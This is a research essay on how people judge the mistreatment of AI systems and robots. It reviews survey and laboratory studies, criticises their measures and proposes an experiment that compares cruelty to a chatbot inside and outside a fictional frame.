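Ready-made lists of reasons allow researchers to compare a large number of acts. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, drew up 100 uses and treatments of AI, from ordering groceries to launching nuclear weapons. Twenty of them concerned how people treat the AI itself. Each of 589 American adults considered 12 items and ticked which of five qualities applied to each one: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. The same people then rated how acceptable each item was, from 1 to 7. Here are some of the averages for treatments of AI, with the share of respondents who ticked three of the qualities:

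| Treatment | Acceptability | Risky | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Apologising to an AI for confusing instructions | 5.25 | 8% | 8% | 46% |
| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 | 29% | 17% | 38% |
| Deleting an AI companion that asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 15% | 14% | 54% |
| Overloading an AI assistant to try to break it | 3.16 | 49% | 36% | 32% |
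| Regularly insulting a voice assistant | 2.82 | 20% | 28% | 45% |

On average, people objected to insulting a voice assistant but were fairly comfortable with deleting a companion that begs to survive. If they were mainly worried that an AI might be a moral patient, we would expect the reverse. The pattern makes more sense if they were judging manners or character, since a person can delete a program without malice.

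The five qualities predicted acceptability remarkably well. Eriksson and colleagues repeatedly worked out a formula from 99 of the items and used it to predict the average rating of the one left out. The predictions captured 91.4 per cent of the variation between items. They also give a separate formula for the 20 treatments of AI:

acceptability = 6.44 − 2.01(risky) + 0.26(benefit) − 2.73(dishonest) − 2.74(unnatural) − 0.81(reduces accountability)

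Each quality stands for the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For insulting a voice assistant, the shares in the same order are 0.20, 0.08, 0.28, 0.45 and 0.25, and the formula gives about 3.9. The actual rating was 2.82, more than a point lower, which is the largest error for any of the 20 treatments. The next largest is for shutting down the AI that claims to be conscious, which people found about a point more acceptable than the formula predicts. With only 20 treatments, these errors are only suggestive, but a likely explanation is that the list omitted relevant qualities. It did not include cruelty, disrespect or harm to the AI, so respondents who objected to insults on those grounds could not record that.

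Some of them may have ticked another box instead. For example, 28 per cent said that insulting a voice assistant was dishonest, though it is hard to see why. People who dislike an act tend to agree with other bad descriptions of it, much as people who condemn someone for harming a robot may then credit the robot with pain. If that happened here, the qualities would predict the verdict so well partly because respondents chose them to fit it. Respondents gave their final rating only after ticking the qualities, but this order doesn't remove the problem, since most people know whether they approve of something before they are asked.

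An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who reject an act call it dishonest, along with 10 per cent of those who accept it. If 80 per cent of people reject act A, half of all respondents will call it dishonest (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent). If only 20 per cent reject act B, 20 per cent of all respondents will call it dishonest. Act A seems much more dishonest, and dishonesty seems to explain why people reject it, even though the rates within each group are the same for both acts.

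Eriksson and colleagues anticipated this objection. They calculated each quality separately among people who accepted an item and people who rejected it, and gave the two groups equal weight. In the example, both acts would score 35 per cent, and the false explanation would disappear. With the real data, the qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation in acceptability. People fitting the qualities to the verdict therefore can't explain all of the original figure, but it might explain a good deal of it.

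It is difficult to say how much. Only about 70 people rated each item, so when nearly everyone rejected an item, perhaps only two or three people accepted it. Their answers would add a lot of noise, which may make the corrected figure too low. The figure may also be too high, because the correction treats everyone who rejected an item the same way, even though someone who loathes an act may call it dishonest more readily than someone who mildly dislikes it.

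One comparison in the table is less open to this doubt. Respondents called apologising to an AI unnatural about as often as insulting one (46 and 45 per cent), but rated the apology 2.4 points more acceptable. If they had chosen "unnatural" only to express disapproval, they should have chosen it far more often for the insults. And if they objected to mistreating a machine only because it seemed strange, they should have disapproved of the apology just as much.

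Familiarity might still contribute, because an act can be common even if it seems unnatural. Apologising to an AI was among the five items respondents reported the most experience with, and across the 20 treatments, those people had more experience with were generally more acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that acceptance and experience reinforce each other. As with players and games, though, acceptance could influence experience, since someone who thinks it wrong to insult a voice assistant has good reason not to do it.

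## Measurement problems with artificial victims

In their media study, Montefiore and colleagues asked participants how acceptable it was to make the character Casey attack a stranger, or to watch or read about the attack. In 6 per cent of the written explanations, participants condemned the attack itself instead. One participant, whose vignette was about a choose-your-own-adventure book, wrote, "Murder is just wrong."

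The instruction to judge the fictional act may have contributed to this, because "fictional" fits Casey's killing better than the player's button press, which really happens.

The misreading probably had little effect on the act gap. Someone who judges the murder or the sexual assault itself will presumably give both the lowest rating, so her answers show no gap. If 6 per cent of respondents did this, the other 94 per cent must have had an average gap of 1.32 points to produce the observed 1.24. The true share could be larger, though, because some people may have misread the question but written only that the scene was immoral.

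Other respondents judged the consequences or the person, one of them writing that choosing such an act is "a reflection of yourself". Three questions would keep the main objects apart:

1. Within the story, how wrong is it for Casey to kill the stranger?
2. How wrong is it for an adult to play this scene alone at home?
3. How good or bad a person would you expect someone who enjoys this scene to be?

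Researchers need to ask a factual question about consequences, such as how likely the player is to become more aggressive, because people who agree that playing is wrong may expect quite different effects.

When a player commits murder in a game, respondents can judge either the fictional murder or the act of playing. A man who insults his chatbot in ordinary use isn't acting in a story, so they can judge only the insult itself. If researchers simply ask "How wrong is this?" about both cases, some respondents will judge the fictional murder, and the results will overstate how wrong they think playing the game is.

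Whose act people are judging also matters. After the vignette, Montefiore and colleagues asked how acceptable it was "for you" to have made Casey do it, whereas their general questions didn't say who was playing, watching or reading. Respondents may be stricter with themselves than with strangers, which could be another reason the general questions produced higher ratings and a smaller act gap.

When Wang and colleagues adapted a set of items about moral dilemmas to the treatment of robots, they changed what was being blamed in a question. The original asked how much blame a repairman deserves for what he does. The new version asks about the blame or praise for "the behaviour of the human", although people normally blame a person for his behaviour, not the behaviour itself.

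### Wrong, blameworthy, disgusting or odd

The word "acceptable" is ambiguous too. A censor may find a film acceptable to release while a host finds it too tasteless to show her guests. "Acceptable" can also mean that nobody would find the film unusual. One of Casey's defenders kept these meanings apart, writing that the killing might be "distasteful or upsetting" and still serve a larger purpose in the game. A less careful respondent might have lowered his rating because of the distaste.

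Researchers can ask separately how wrong an act is, how much blame the person deserves, how disgusting it is and how odd it is. They should first check that respondents can tell the questions apart, using acts for which the answers ought to differ:

| Act | Wrong | Blameworthy | Disgusting | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man spreads a lie about a colleague | High | High | Low | Low |
| A technician secretly deletes a customer's data because her boss threatens her | High | Lower | Low | Low |
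| A cleaner wipes vomit off a hospital robot | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A man wishes his dishwasher good night | Low | Low | Low | High |

If people's ratings roughly follow this pattern, their ratings of the man who torments his chatbot become much more informative. High scores for disgust and oddness with a low score for wrongness would suggest that people find the scene merely unpleasant and unfamiliar. High scores for wrongness and blame with a low score for oddness would count against that explanation.

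The questions don't measure separate reactions if one general feeling determines all the answers. People call a corrupt politician disgusting without feeling sick, so a high disgust rating may only mean that they think the act is wrong. Asking how queasy they feel, or how willing they would be to touch something the person being judged had used, may help to distinguish physical disgust from moral disapproval. If all four answers still rise and fall together in every scenario, the researchers have measured only one reaction.

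### Questions that agree too little or too much

Wang and colleagues had this problem with their 24 statements about courage, justice, prudence and temperance, which together had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.987. Their three permissibility questions had the opposite problem, with an alpha of 0.288. When the questions have similar spreads of answers, alpha is approximately

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

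where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. By this formula, the average correlation is about 0.76 for the 24 statements and about 0.12 for the three questions. The number of questions makes a large difference. Twenty-four statements that correlated at only 0.12 would have an alpha of 0.76, which many researchers would consider good enough.

A very high alpha can mean that people are answering from a general impression. In one scenario, Grace trips a cleaning robot and laughs when it falls. Readers had to say whether she asks for advice before important decisions and whether she can identify her emotions. The story contains no information about either, so they probably went by how much they disliked her. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that people responded along a simple scale from good to bad. Ratings of the four virtues correlate with one another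 at 0.90 to 0.94, or 0.94 to 0.98 after correction for measurement error.

Still, people rated the virtues differently when a story gave them reason to. Zoe, who runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's arm, averaged about 8.1 out of 10 for courage and 6.8 for prudence. A doctor who ignores safety rules in pursuit of a breakthrough averaged 5.3 for courage and 3.6 for justice. These figures assume that the headings of the published table are the wrong way round, because the averages fit the stories much better that way. Only about 15 people read each story, but the differences make sense.

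The low alpha of the permissibility questions may be partly due to their wording. Respondents rated how "permissible/impermissible" the behaviour was, how "right/wrong" it was, and how much "blame/praise" it deserved. The first two pairs begin with the good end and the third begins with the bad end. A respondent who expects the numbers to follow the order of the words will use the third scale in the opposite direction. According to the paper, all three scales also ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", labels that don't fit questions beginning with "how".

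Survey designers often reverse a question and recode the answers before combining them, so that a 2 on a ten-point scale becomes a 9. Wang and colleagues do not mention any recoding. However, a reversed question that everyone understood would normally make alpha negative if left unrecoded. If each pair of the three questions correlated at 0.8 when all ran in the same direction, reversing one would give an alpha of about −1.7. A small positive value is easier to explain if respondents disagreed about the direction. For instance, if the first two questions correlate at 0.9 and about 65 per cent of people use the third one backwards, alpha is 0.29. This is only one possible explanation, but it shows that alpha can be low even when nobody answers carelessly.

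Unreliable measures also make correlations look weaker than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, the permissibility score could correlate with the courage score at no more than √(0.288 × 0.961), or about 0.53, even if permissibility and courage were perfectly related. The observed correlation is 0.70, and the correlations with the other three virtues are between 0.65 and 0.67. So the permissibility score is probably less noisy than its alpha suggests, unless some shared error, such as a habit of choosing high numbers, has inflated the correlations. It is still unclear what the score measures, but Wang and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can check how the three questions relate to one another.

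Unequal reliability can also favour one explanation over another. For example, beliefs about a chatbot's mind and beliefs about its user's character might both have a true correlation of 0.5 with condemnation, which is itself measured with a reliability of 0.8. If researchers measure mind attribution with six good questions (reliability 0.95) and character with one vague question (0.4), the observed correlations will be about 0.44 for mind and 0.28 for character. People will seem to care more about the machine's mind, although the whole difference comes from the questionnaire. Studies that compare the two explanations should measure both equally well. Researchers can't calculate alpha for a single question like the one about Casey, because there is nothing to compare it with, but they could estimate its reliability by asking some respondents the same question again two weeks later.

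### Descriptions that respondents don't believe

Readers don't always believe a vignette that says a chatbot feels pain. In one experiment, Pauketat and colleagues told some participants that a hypothetical assistant called Corion has a wide range of moods and emotions, and told others that it has none. Participants then rated to what extent Corion has capacities such as feeling pain, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average was 69 among those told it has emotions and 6 among those told it has none, so participants accepted the denial more readily than the claim. Ratings in the first group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26.

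Some readers who gave a low rating may have thought Corion feels things faintly. But others probably doubted the description, and people bring very different beliefs to such a study. Pauketat and colleagues cite evidence that many laypeople think sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030, while experts agree that it doesn't exist yet. Someone who is sure no machine can feel will reject "this AI feels pain", and someone who thinks ChatGPT is already conscious may reject "this AI feels nothing".

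People also infer traits that a description doesn't mention. Describing Corion as autonomous raised its rated sentience by about 30 points, so an experiment meant to test the effect of autonomy alone would also have changed beliefs about whether Corion can feel.

When participants doubt that a robot can feel pain, an experiment can underestimate how much its pain would matter to them. Wieringa and colleagues gave the robot George emotional abilities, which made stabbing it seem at most about 0.3 points worse but also raised belief in its pain by only about one point on a seven-point scale. If condemnation rose in proportion to belief, a reader who moved from complete denial to complete conviction would judge the stabbing between half a point and two points more harshly. This estimate goes far beyond what the data can support, but it suggests that people who condemned the stabbing without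 believing George felt pain might condemn it more if they did.

Excluding people who didn't accept the description undoes the random assignment, as it did when Bartneck and Keijsers excluded viewers who doubted their film. It is better to keep everyone and adjust for the incomplete change in belief. Suppose that telling people a chatbot feels pain raises their condemnation of its abuser by 0.5 points (an invented figure) and their belief in its pain by 63 points out of 100, the difference between the two Corion groups. Dividing 0.5 by 0.63 gives an effect of about 0.8 points for a complete change of belief. This calculation assumes that the description affects condemnation only through this belief and that the effect is proportional to the change in belief.

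Readers may more easily accept a surprising claim about a hypothetical AI like Corion because they have no experience of it that could contradict the claim. Pauketat and colleagues call their approach "science fiction science". Using a hypothetical AI also has a drawback for research on fictional convention, because a machine that has feelings and a bad day at work may remind readers of stories they know. Researchers could compare responses to Corion with responses to a more modest claim about a real system, such as that some experts think there is a small chance it has feelings.

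### Saying and doing

The evidence so far comes from questionnaires, but in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), people could act on their judgement. Each of 85 participants, nearly all students, planned a week of activities with a small humanoid robot called Nao and then played a question game with it. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of these participants left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object.

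The pleading clearly made a difference, although 70 per cent of those who heard it still tried to switch the robot off. This fits reasonably well with the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, whose respondents leaned towards accepting the shutdown of an AI that asks to continue. But switching a robot off does not necessarily express a moral judgement. Participants rated the loudspeaker's offer 2.92 on average, on a scale from 1 ("request") to 5 ("free choice"), so many of them must have thought the experimenter wanted them to switch the robot off.

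Leaving the robot on is also ambiguous. Of the 14 people who did, eight said they felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will, but two were curious about what would happen next and two were afraid of doing something wrong. (Some gave more than one reason.) One man who mentioned the robot's fear added that "as a good human" one does not want to frighten anyone or anything. His answer combines the robot's feelings with his own character, which is hard to capture by recording whether he pressed the button.

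Horstmann and colleagues also measured how long people hesitated before switching the robot off. Those who had heard it plead to stay on waited about 10 seconds on average, and the others about 5. The wait was longest, at 14 seconds, when a strictly businesslike robot suddenly began to plead. When a friendly robot pleaded, people waited only 6 seconds, although they liked the friendly robot better. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden change confused people. If so, hesitation partly measures surprise, and using it as a measure of moral reluctance would lead to the odd conclusion that people have more scruples about a businesslike robot than a friendly one.

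People's behaviour and their apparent feelings differed more sharply in a robot version of Milgram's obedience study, which Horstmann and colleagues summarise. Every participant followed the experimenter's instructions and gave the robot the highest shock of 450 volts, compared with only 40 per cent in the matching experiment with a human victim. Yet the participants appeared uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, which a measure based only on the shocks would miss. Many of Milgram's original participants also famously objected while obeying, so obedience under pressure is poor evidence of approval, whether the victim is a person or a robot.

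In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners*, Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017) staged the mistreatment in front of witnesses. Small groups discussed which items to save from a shipwreck, and either a Nao robot or a laptop with a similar animated face recorded their choices. The device made two planned mistakes. In half the groups, an actor posing as a participant then insulted it, for example by calling it stupid. Afterwards, 80 people filled in a survey.

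A yes-or-no question about whether the robot or computer "was mistreated" produced no significant result (p = 0.058). On a second question, which used a seven-point scale and defined mistreatment as behaviour "meant to damage, insult, or belittle another", the four conditions differed clearly (p < 0.001), and people saw more mistreatment of the insulted robot than of the insulted laptop (p < 0.05). The longer scale probably helped, since it records degrees of mistreatment that a yes-or-no answer can't.

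But the definition also changed the question. The actor mistreats the robot under this definition if he means to insult it, so a witness can agree that he mistreats it without thinking he is wrong to do so. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish whether people accepted the treatment. Future studies should ask separately whether the actor insulted the robot and whether he was wrong to do so.

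The comparison has other weaknesses. The robot could wave and wipe away tears, and people were much less familiar with it than with the laptop (2.5 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), so its novelty may have made the insults more noticeable. Participants watched in groups of three or four. If one winced, the others probably saw it, so 80 answers from such groups contain less information than 80 from people who watched alone.

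The witnesses had a chance to intervene, but the study reports only their survey answers. A researcher with a recording of the sessions could count how many objected, comforted the robot or laughed along. Silence would be hard to interpret, because people often say nothing when a stranger is rude to a waiter. Researchers would learn more by giving each witness a private and easy way to act, such as a button that ends the actor's turn, and later asking the same person how wrong the insults were. Other witnesses could watch the actor abuse a printer, to show how often people press the button just to stop an unpleasant scene.

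### Panels, guesses and machine-written answers

Students at a German university and visitors to a library in Nevada are not typical of the public, and online panels only partly solve this problem. Even a demographically matched sample, like that of Montefiore and colleagues, can differ from the population in religion, politics or time spent online. Montefiore and colleagues also warned participants about disturbing content before they agreed to take part. Those who most dislike fictional violence may have declined, which would make the remaining sample more tolerant than the public. Pauketat and colleagues advertised their research as a "Social Science Study", which avoids attracting people with strong views on AI, but researchers can't ethically be so vague about sexual violence.

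Researchers usually remove people who fail an attention check, such as an instruction to select "Very morally acceptable". Removing them after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. In the first experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, 14 people failed in the group that read about an autonomous AI and six failed in the other group. These numbers are too small to have affected the comparison much, but checking attention before assignment would avoid the risk.

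Attentive respondents cause a different problem, because they are the most likely to work out what a study is about. Gundry and Deterding (2018), in *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection With Games*, note that participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and that research on games may make players and non-players anxious about stereotypes in different ways. Their literature survey does not measure the size of these effects. A lifelong player who reads about murder in a game may suspect that the researchers want to show that games corrupt people, and may answer leniently to defend his hobby. Such answers could account for some of the association between gaming experience and tolerance, even if gaming does not change what players believe.

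Showing each participant only one vignette hides the comparison between murder and sexual assault, unless general questions put the two side by side. At the end, researchers can ask participants what they thought the study was testing. They can also measure how much participants adjust their answers to meet expectations, by telling one extra group that the researchers expect lenient answers and another that they expect strict ones. If the average ratings of these groups differ by only 0.2 points, guesses about what the researchers want are unlikely to explain a 1.24-point gap between the two acts, but they might if the groups differ by a whole point.

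A respondent can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, or let a browser agent complete the whole survey. Attention checks offer little protection, since a language model can easily follow an instruction to choose a particular option. Neither Montefiore and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report checking for AI-generated answers.

Written reasons are especially vulnerable to respondents' use of chatbots. Someone who feels that a scene is wrong but can't say why might leave a blank or type three words, while a chatbot will produce a paragraph about harm, dignity and character. If many respondents used one, moral reasons would seem more common than they are and moral dumbfounding rarer. The effect on ratings is harder to predict. Answers unrelated to the vignette would shrink the act gap, but a model trained on published discussions of the Gamer's Dilemma might reproduce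 the gap closely.

Recording whether people type or paste their explanations would catch some chatbot-written answers, but not those that people retype. Interviewing a random tenth of the sample by video would be a stronger check. If interviewees gave vaguer reasons than people who wrote theirs, the writers might have used a chatbot, or the interviewees might have felt awkward discussing violence with a stranger. To help tell which, the interviewer could ask half the interviewees to type their reasons during the call.

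## A study that would separate the explanations

Better questions would solve many of these measurement problems, but they wouldn't show whether people who condemn a man for tormenting his chatbot do so for moral reasons or because of fictional convention. To find out, researchers would have to present the same mistreatment both inside and outside a story, test many acts instead of one or two, and vary the system's capacity to feel separately from the user's motive. Nobody has collected data with the design proposed below.

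Searches of arXiv and the wider web, which did not cover every database, turned up no experiment that crossed a fictional frame with the mistreatment of an AI. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a simple robotic object, and varied whether it moved in a lifelike way and came with a story. People's hesitation was more closely related to their general empathy when the robot had a story. But the story only gave the robot a background and did not make the blow fictional.

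In the closest precedent, which didn't involve AI, Sabo and Giner-Sorolla (2017, *Imagining wrong*) ran five experiments comparing judgements of wrongs committed in real life with judgements of the same wrongs imagined, watched in a film or performed in a game. Some of the acts hurt another person, such as shouting at a girlfriend or lying to get a job. Others broke norms about the body but harmed nobody else. Fiction softened people's judgements of the harmful acts more than their judgements of the bodily ones. In the last two experiments, people judged the harmful acts to be worse than the bodily ones in real life but less bad in fiction, so the result isn't just due to ratings reaching the end of the scale.

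This resembles the Gamer's Dilemma but doesn't explain it, because none of the bodily acts was an assault. It does suggest that how much fiction excuses an act depends on the kind of act. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla also found that video games generally softened judgements more than other fiction did, whereas Montefiore and colleagues found people stricter about games than about films. Montefiore and colleagues asked about much graver acts and had participants judge themselves, while Sabo and Giner-Sorolla had them judge a stranger. The proposed study uses a stranger throughout.

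### Choosing the acts

The researchers would begin with about 120 wrongs that a person can commit by typing. This rules out murder and sexual assault, which a user can write into a story but can't commit against a chatbot addressed as itself. Those two acts need a smaller companion experiment.

One group would rate how wrong each act would be if done to a person in real life. Another group would rate how often games and films include the act and whether they present it as normal. Using separate groups prevents people's disapproval of an act from influencing their estimates of how common it is in fiction. The second group would also rate how stories usually portray someone who does the act to a robot, since familiar stories about abused robots may make people less tolerant of it rather than more.

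The researchers would then pick 40 acts covering all four combinations of wrongness and commonness. The examples here are guesses that the ratings might contradict.

| | Common in games and films | Rare in games and films |
|---|---|---|
| **Very wrong in reality** | Threatening to kill a prisoner | Persuading a grieving mother that she caused her child's death |
| **Slightly wrong in reality** | Taunting a beaten opponent | Making someone repeat a long answer for no reason |

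Acts chosen without regard to this table's categories would not fill it evenly. Across the 20 treatments of AI that Eriksson and colleagues studied, as in their other two groups of items, people's average experience of an act correlated with its acceptability at about 0.7. If an act's commonness in fiction is similarly related to its wrongness, statistics alone will not separate their effects.

Suppose, for example, that commonness has no effect on judgements but correlates at −0.7 with wrongness, which the researchers measure with a reliability of 0.8. A regression that includes both will still show an effect of commonness 23 per cent as large as the true effect of wrongness. This happens because the measure misses part of each act's wrongness, and commonness partly predicts the missing part. If the two were uncorrelated, this false effect would disappear.

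The pretest also has to be large. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla had 132 people each rate six of 42 vignettes, or about 19 ratings per vignette. They chose four that did not differ significantly in wrongness, two of each kind. In the later experiment, the real-life harmful acts averaged 5.01 and the bodily acts 4.01. When researchers select acts because their averages agree in a small sample, some of the agreement is chance and won't recur. A hundred ratings per act would be safer, which means 600 people for each question if everyone rates 20 acts. New participants should then rate the chosen 40, and the analysis should use the new ratings.

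A set of acts built this way is artificial. It can show how commonness affects people's opinions when wrongness stays the same, but not how much convention contributes to their opinions about the acts they usually come across.

### One exchange in three frames

Every participant reads about Tom, an adult who spends twenty minutes alone at home typing to "Mara". The same AI model writes Mara's replies in every version. Tom chooses all his own words, and for any given act the vignette quotes the same messages and the same pleas to stop. Only the introduction changes:

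- **Game character:** Tom is playing a text adventure, and Mara is a character in it.
- **Role-play:** Tom has asked a chatbot to play Mara, a character in a story he is making up.
- **Direct address:** Mara is the chatbot's own name, and Tom is talking to it without any game or story.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* describes how users already build stories with chatbots, so the role-play version should seem plausible to readers. Comparing it with direct address would show how fiction affects readers' judgements, and comparing it with the game would show whether games have their own customs.

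Participants would also rate how much control Tom had and how real the exchange seemed. Montefiore and colleagues asked their participants about control, and the average rating was 6.41 out of 7 for the two media meant to offer a lot of it and 1.45 for the other two. In the proposed study, the average control rating should be about the same in all three frames.

Readers may attribute the pleas to a fictional Mara in the first two frames, as they would attribute an actor's screams to the character, but to the system itself in the third. This difference is hard to remove. Role-play would then seem more acceptable because readers think that nothing suffers, which is a moral reason. The study should therefore ask every reader how likely it is that the system, as distinct from the character, felt anything.

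### The capacity to feel and the user's motive

Half the participants in each frame read that independent scientists examined the system and found no sign that it can feel. The other half read that the scientists see a real chance that it can feel distress. In their conjoint experiment on harming imaginary AIs, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) described only the AIs' behaviour, because some people think an AI can't have feelings at all. This study can't do the same, because Mara has to behave identically in every version. But readers at least have to accept less when they are told what scientists think than when they are told flatly that Mara suffers.

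A result obtained this way might not hold for people facing a machine. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) found in two online experiments that how they introduced a robot and how it behaved each changed how much of a mind people saw in it. When they combined the two in a real-world experiment, neither had the same effect. They tentatively suggest that mind perception is harder to influence in person, where people have much more to go on than a description. If capacity to feel matters in the proposed study, a laboratory version should follow.

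Tom's motive varies independently. In one version he is curious how the system will reply, and in the other he enjoys being cruel. Making him a professional safety tester would make his motive more obviously innocent, but participants might then excuse him because his work benefits other people. The text should not say that Tom enjoys making Mara *suffer*, because that would imply that Mara can suffer.

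Three frames, two descriptions of the system and two motives make twelve versions. Each participant gets one version at random, so nobody can compare frames or motives, and judges eight of the 40 acts, also chosen at random. For each act, participants rate what Tom does at his keyboard on separate scales for wrongness, blame, disgust and oddness.

### What each view predicts

The table compares four simplified views. "Commonness" means how often an act appears in games and films, with its wrongness in real life held constant.

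| View | Commonness | Capacity to feel | Cruel motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional convention | Raises acceptance in the game and the role-play, but hardly at all in direct address | Little effect | Little effect |
| Concern for the victim | No effect | Lowers acceptance in all three frames, because the system is the same | Little effect |
| Concern about character | No effect | Little effect | Lowers acceptance even when the system shows no sign of feeling |
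| "It's only fiction" | No effect | Matters only in direct address | Matters only in direct address |

The last row is amoralism about fiction. Unlike the conventional view, it excuses rare acts in a story as readily as common ones. Stating Tom's motive also keeps readers from guessing at a worse one when he writes a cruelty that is rare in fiction.

People may well combine these views. Suppose, using invented figures, that in the two fictional frames common acts are rated one point more acceptable than rare ones, and the cruel motive lowers Tom's rating by only 0.3 points. Suppose also that in direct address commonness makes no difference and the cruel motive lowers his rating by 1.5 points. People would then be judging mainly by convention inside stories and by concern about character outside them. Such a person could be untroubled by a pedestrian's death in *Grand Theft Auto V* and still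 object to the man with the chatbot.

In another mixed pattern, the cruel motive might lower Tom's rating by 0.8 points when the system shows no sign of feeling and by 1.6 when it may feel distress. People would be objecting to his character in both cases, and more strongly when his cruelty might have a victim. That would support both moral views, so it would be a mistake to ask which is the real explanation.

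Several results would do little to separate the explanations. If role-play made every act more acceptable by the same amount and nothing else had an effect, the cause might be amoralism, the purpose that a story gives to an act, or a broad convention that anything goes in stories. If commonness raised acceptance equally in all three frames, the pretest might have missed some way in which the common acts are less wrong, or people might mind any familiar act less. Neither would be a convention specific to fiction. Finding no effect of capacity to feel would mean little if participants' beliefs about the system hardly changed. And if almost everyone gave the worst acts the lowest rating, the ratings could not go lower if something else made those acts seem worse.

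Even the clearest result for convention would leave open whether the custom itself has a moral origin.

### How many people the study needs

The companion experiment is easier to plan. Four groups would each judge Tom for one act, either murder or sexual assault of an adult, in either the game or the role-play. If people tolerate virtual killing because of a custom peculiar to games, the difference between their judgements of the two acts should shrink in the role-play, which has no history of that custom. If the custom applies to stories in general, the difference should stay about the same.

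In the media study by Montefiore and colleagues, the act gap was 1.24 points. Suppose it halves in the role-play, so that the change to detect is 0.62 points. The ratings in that study had a standard deviation of about 1.9 for each act. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the number of people in each group is:

n = 4 × (standard deviation)² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (change)²

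n = 4 × 1.9² × 7.85 / 0.62² = 4 × 3.61 × 7.85 / 0.384 ≈ 295

The 4 is there because the change depends on four averages, each with its own sampling error. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of success. Four groups of 295 make 1,180 people.

Detecting the original gap of 1.24 points between two groups takes about 37 people per group. Detecting half that gap takes four times as many, and comparing two differences instead of two averages doubles the number, so each group must be eight times as large.

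Montefiore and colleagues had 83 to 87 people per vignette. An experiment with 85 people in each of four groups would have about a one in three chance of detecting a halving of the gap. Their tests pooled pairs of vignettes, which gave about 170 people per group and raised the chance to roughly 57 per cent. They did not report an interaction between act and control in their vignettes, but with samples of this size, that is only weak evidence that control leaves the gap unchanged.

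Their general questions did show such an interaction. The gap was 0.84 points for games and choose-your-own-adventure books and 0.58 for films and novels, a difference of 0.26. An experiment with one vignette per person would need nearly 1,700 people in each group to detect a change that small. The figure of 295 may be slightly too high for its intended purpose, because a standard deviation of 1.9 includes differences between media. The published test statistics imply about 1.7 within a single vignette, which would reduce the number to 236. Planning for 295 leaves some room for people who fail attention checks.

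### Acts as a sample

Murder and sexual assault differ in how often games show them, but also in how long the victim suffers, which groups the victims usually belong to and whether the act is ever justified. In an experiment that compares only these two acts, adding participants would give a more precise estimate of the gap in judgements but would not show which of these differences produced it.

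Researchers who want to draw conclusions about common and rare acts in general have to treat the acts as a sample, just as they treat the respondents. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that this doesn't require drawing the acts at random from every possible act. It is enough that the researchers could have chosen others. Statisticians call the resulting terms random effects. For the game and the role-play combined, compared with direct address, a simplified version of the model is:

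acceptability = a + b(wrongness) + c(commonness) + f(fiction) + g(commonness × fiction) + motive + capacity + person + act + (act × fiction) + error

Here "fiction" is 1 for the game and the role-play and 0 for direct address. The conventional view predicts that g is above zero and c is close to zero. The model has three random effects. "Person" is a respondent's general leniency, and "act" covers anything else that makes an act more or less acceptable. "Act × fiction" allows fiction to excuse some acts more than others for reasons unrelated to commonness, as it did in Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's experiments. Without this term, the researchers would be too confident about g, because they would treat thousands of ratings of 40 acts as if each were of a different act.

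The acts differ enough to make this necessary. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, systematic differences between the items accounted for 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings.

*Power contours* (2019) points out that when many people judge the same set of items, the number of items and the differences between them limit what a study can detect, even with infinitely many participants. For the proposed study, the next table gives the smallest value of g, in points per standard deviation of commonness, that a comparison of the role-play with direct address would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

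| Number of acts | 1,200 participants | Unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

These rough figures assume that the benefit an act gets from fiction varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for reasons other than commonness, and that ratings otherwise vary by 1.4 points after allowing for each person's general leniency. With ten acts, recruiting more than 1,200 people would barely reduce the smallest detectable effect, but going from ten acts to 40 nearly halves it.

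On similar assumptions, a study with 1,200 participants could detect an average effect of about a quarter of a point for either motive or capacity to feel. That is close to the upper end of the range for the effect that emotional abilities seem to have had on judgements of stabbing the robot George, so the study could still miss a weak concern for the victim. The researchers should use the pretest ratings to simulate the full design before recruiting anyone.

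### Creating a convention and comparing countries

The main study assigns frames and motives at random, but it cannot randomly assign how often an act has appeared in fiction. Acts that are common in fiction may differ from rare ones in some way that no pretest measured. Adjusting for participants' gaming experience would not remove such a difference.

Researchers could create a small convention instead. They would choose two mild wrongs that fiction rarely shows, such as making a beaten opponent apologise for losing and giving someone a new name against her wishes. One group would play twenty short interactive stories in which characters routinely do the first and nobody remarks on it. A second group would play the same stories with the second act replacing the first. Both groups would then judge both acts, in the role-play or in direct address. If each group is more tolerant of the act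 it has seen, but only in the role-play, exposure to fiction has changed its judgements of fiction.

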